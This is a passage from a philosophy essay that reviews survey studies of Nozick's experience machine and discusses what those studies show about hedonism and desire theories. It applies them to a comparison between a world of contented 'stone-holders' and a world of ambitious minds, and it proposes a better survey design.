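In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students Nozick's question, and 66 preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that the example rules out, such as a worry that the machine might not work properly. Others cited responsibilities to other people, or said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as Nozick's original version required.

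He then changed the question in stages. He reduced these practical worries, asked about a stranger called Boris instead of the student, and finally supposed that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened there.

| Version | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's, for oneself | 16% |
| Fewer practical worries, for oneself | about 32% |
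| Fewer practical worries, for a stranger | about 44% |
| For a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine | about 55% |

Weijers concludes that the last version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter. That seems right, since about eighty students answered it, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 43% to 66%. The stage that deals most directly with the status quo also accounts for less than a third of the total change, and removing practical worries made a bigger difference.

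In a later online survey of 140 people in the United States, Weijers found that 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and 68% of them thought they should accept too. He had asked both groups to ignore the effects on family and friends, so the difference might suggest that people can't easily follow such instructions. But the change also made reality worse for the person choosing, who would have no family or friends left there. People who chose the machine in this version may still have cared very much about real friends.

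Löhr, in *the experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence that training does not protect philosophers from these mistakes. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople ignored part of the example or added something to it. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. So the fact that many philosophers dislike the simple world is not much better evidence than the fact that many other people do.

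### Comparing two lives

Asking people whether they would plug in shows what they would choose, which may differ from what they think is good for them. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) proposes comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one in reality and the other in a machine. If the real life is better for the person living it, hedonism is false, because both lives contain the same pleasure. Nobody in the example moves from one life to the other, so there is no status quo for anyone to prefer. Lin thinks the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive one.

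In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed Weijers's example so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in real life. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland suggests that many of those who chose the machine for Weijers's Boris were not hedonists. They may have thought that reality was good for Boris but that a large gain in pleasure was better. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. Someone comparing the two worlds could likewise think that ambition makes a life better but still rank the simple world higher because its inhabitants are so much more satisfied.

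Buscicchi objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland has the reasonable reply that people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many others had thought so, we would also expect the answers to be split more evenly between the two boxes.

A more serious difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. When two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one means giving up no happiness, so even someone who is 99% sure that only happiness matters should choose it in case he is wrong. His choice shows that he thinks reality might be worth something, but he may think it is worth very little.

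Lin's method would have the same limitation if we applied it to the two worlds. Suppose an ambitious mind meets seven of its goals one year and eight the next, and so averages 10 points a year for its goals, the same as a stone-holder. Most people would probably say that the ambitious life is better. But in the original example, the ambitious mind is 6 points behind, or 1 point behind if its wish to be ambitious counts at ordinary strength. People who prefer the ambitious life when the scores are equal may not think ambition makes up for that difference.

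Weijers and Nicholls would instead ask people to rate, from 1 to 10, how good a very happy life in a machine and a slightly happy life in reality are for the person living each. People could then rate both lives the same, and anyone who rated the real life higher would have to think that reality made up for the lost happiness.

### Wanting to plug in

Desire theorists often think the experience machine is a problem only for hedonists. A novelist wants to write a novel, not just seem to write one. If she plugs in, all ten of her goals fail and she scores −20 for them, however successful she feels.

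*The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (Lowe and Stenberg, 2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is also one for desire theorists. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) also questions the usual view that desire theories avoid the problem. One of Lowe and Stenberg's two objections is much like the familiar objection to hedonism. Some people want to plug in, and as Buscicchi points out, a desire theory implies that their lives would go better in the machine. Anyone who thinks life in a tank is bad for everyone has to reject that implication.

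In their other objection, Lowe and Stenberg ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Suppose the novelist could come to want only the experience of achieving each of her ten goals, as strongly as she now wants to achieve them. The machine could give her all ten experiences, so she would score 20 a year inside it, compared with 4 for her goals outside. Under the summative rule, it seems she should acquire the new desires and then plug in.

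Like Forrester's desire machine, this is a case of conversion, so a desire theorist can answer that only the desires the person already has should count. That answer doesn't help with someone who has only ever wanted experiences. Her life in the tank frustrates none of her desires, so anyone who still thinks it is a poor life must have another reason for thinking so.

Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it" and that we desire it because it is important. On his view, a person in an experience machine lacks something good even if she never wanted it. Critics who think the same about a stone-holder are relying on the worth of what minds want, not on preferences about preferences.

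### What carries over to the two worlds

Several of the distortions in these surveys shouldn't affect a comparison of the two worlds, because there is no machine that could break down, and creating stone-holders from nothing doesn't require anyone to abandon a family or an old life.

But people who compare the worlds live in one much more like the ambitious world, and may prefer it because they are used to it. We could test this by reversing the example, as De Brigard did. Suppose stone-holders have filled the galaxy for a million years and no ambitious mind has ever existed. Someone proposes that when the present stone-holders die, they be replaced with an equal number of ambitious minds, each failing at four goals in ten. A person who opposes this, and would also oppose replacing ambitious minds with stone-holders, may just favour whatever exists. A person who welcomes it has passed one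 test, although she may still be partial to her own kind of life.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests risk aversion as another possible reason people refuse the machine. Here, risk aversion would probably favor the stone-holders' world, because a stone-holder never fails at anything. If people who dislike risk still prefer the ambitious world, their preference is slightly better evidence that they see something good in it.

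The biggest difference is that the stone-holders are not deceived. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive options, including a pill, and found that 29% of people accepted the machine while 53% accepted the pill. Buscicchi notes that the pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Some of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to come from the illusion, or perhaps from the tank and electrodes, and the simple world has none of these.

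Nozick also described a case closer to the stone-holders, a happy life of "mindless pleasures or bovine contentment". He thought we would give up some happiness for more depth. The case doesn't involve deception, but his claim is one philosopher's estimate of what other people would choose, and he doesn't say how much happiness they would give up.

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, came closer to asking about a whole population. She imagined every sentient being connected to a machine that produced constant pleasure, like a heroin high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of the people she asked at a Chinese university said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

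This suggests that people can reject a contented future even when it contains no false experiences. But Inglis didn't ask them to compare it with a future of ambitious minds that often fail. They may have imagined someone connecting everybody now alive, which would be mass conversion. Buscicchi adds that they may have found the machine boring or disgusting, although nobody connected to it would be bored. We can also learn little from their answers about satisfied preferences, since the machine gives its users pleasure without satisfying their preferences about the world.

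A survey comparing the two worlds would have to describe two new populations of equal size and make clear that neither replaces anyone. Participants could rate how good each kind of life is for the mind living it, on the scale Weijers and Nicholls suggest. They could then say separately which world is better, with "equally good" as an option. If they rated the stone-holders' lives higher but said the ambitious world was better, they would be judging the worlds by something besides well-being. The researchers should also ask whether participants imagined the stone-holders as bored or secretly wishing for more.

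To test whether preferences about preferences matter to people, the researchers could give some participants a description that omits the ambitious minds' wish to be ambitious but is otherwise the same. They could tell other participants that the stone-holders approve of wanting only a stone. If neither change affected the ranking, people would probably be responding to something else, such as the value of novels and theorems. If both changes made the simple world look better, that would be some evidence that people give weight to such preferences.

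Researchers should also vary how many goals the ambitious minds achieve, to see how much failure people will accept for the sake of ambition. They would need many more participants than the earlier studies had. To have a good chance of telling a 55% majority from an even split, they would need almost 800 people for each version, about ten times as many as answered Weijers's final question about Boris.
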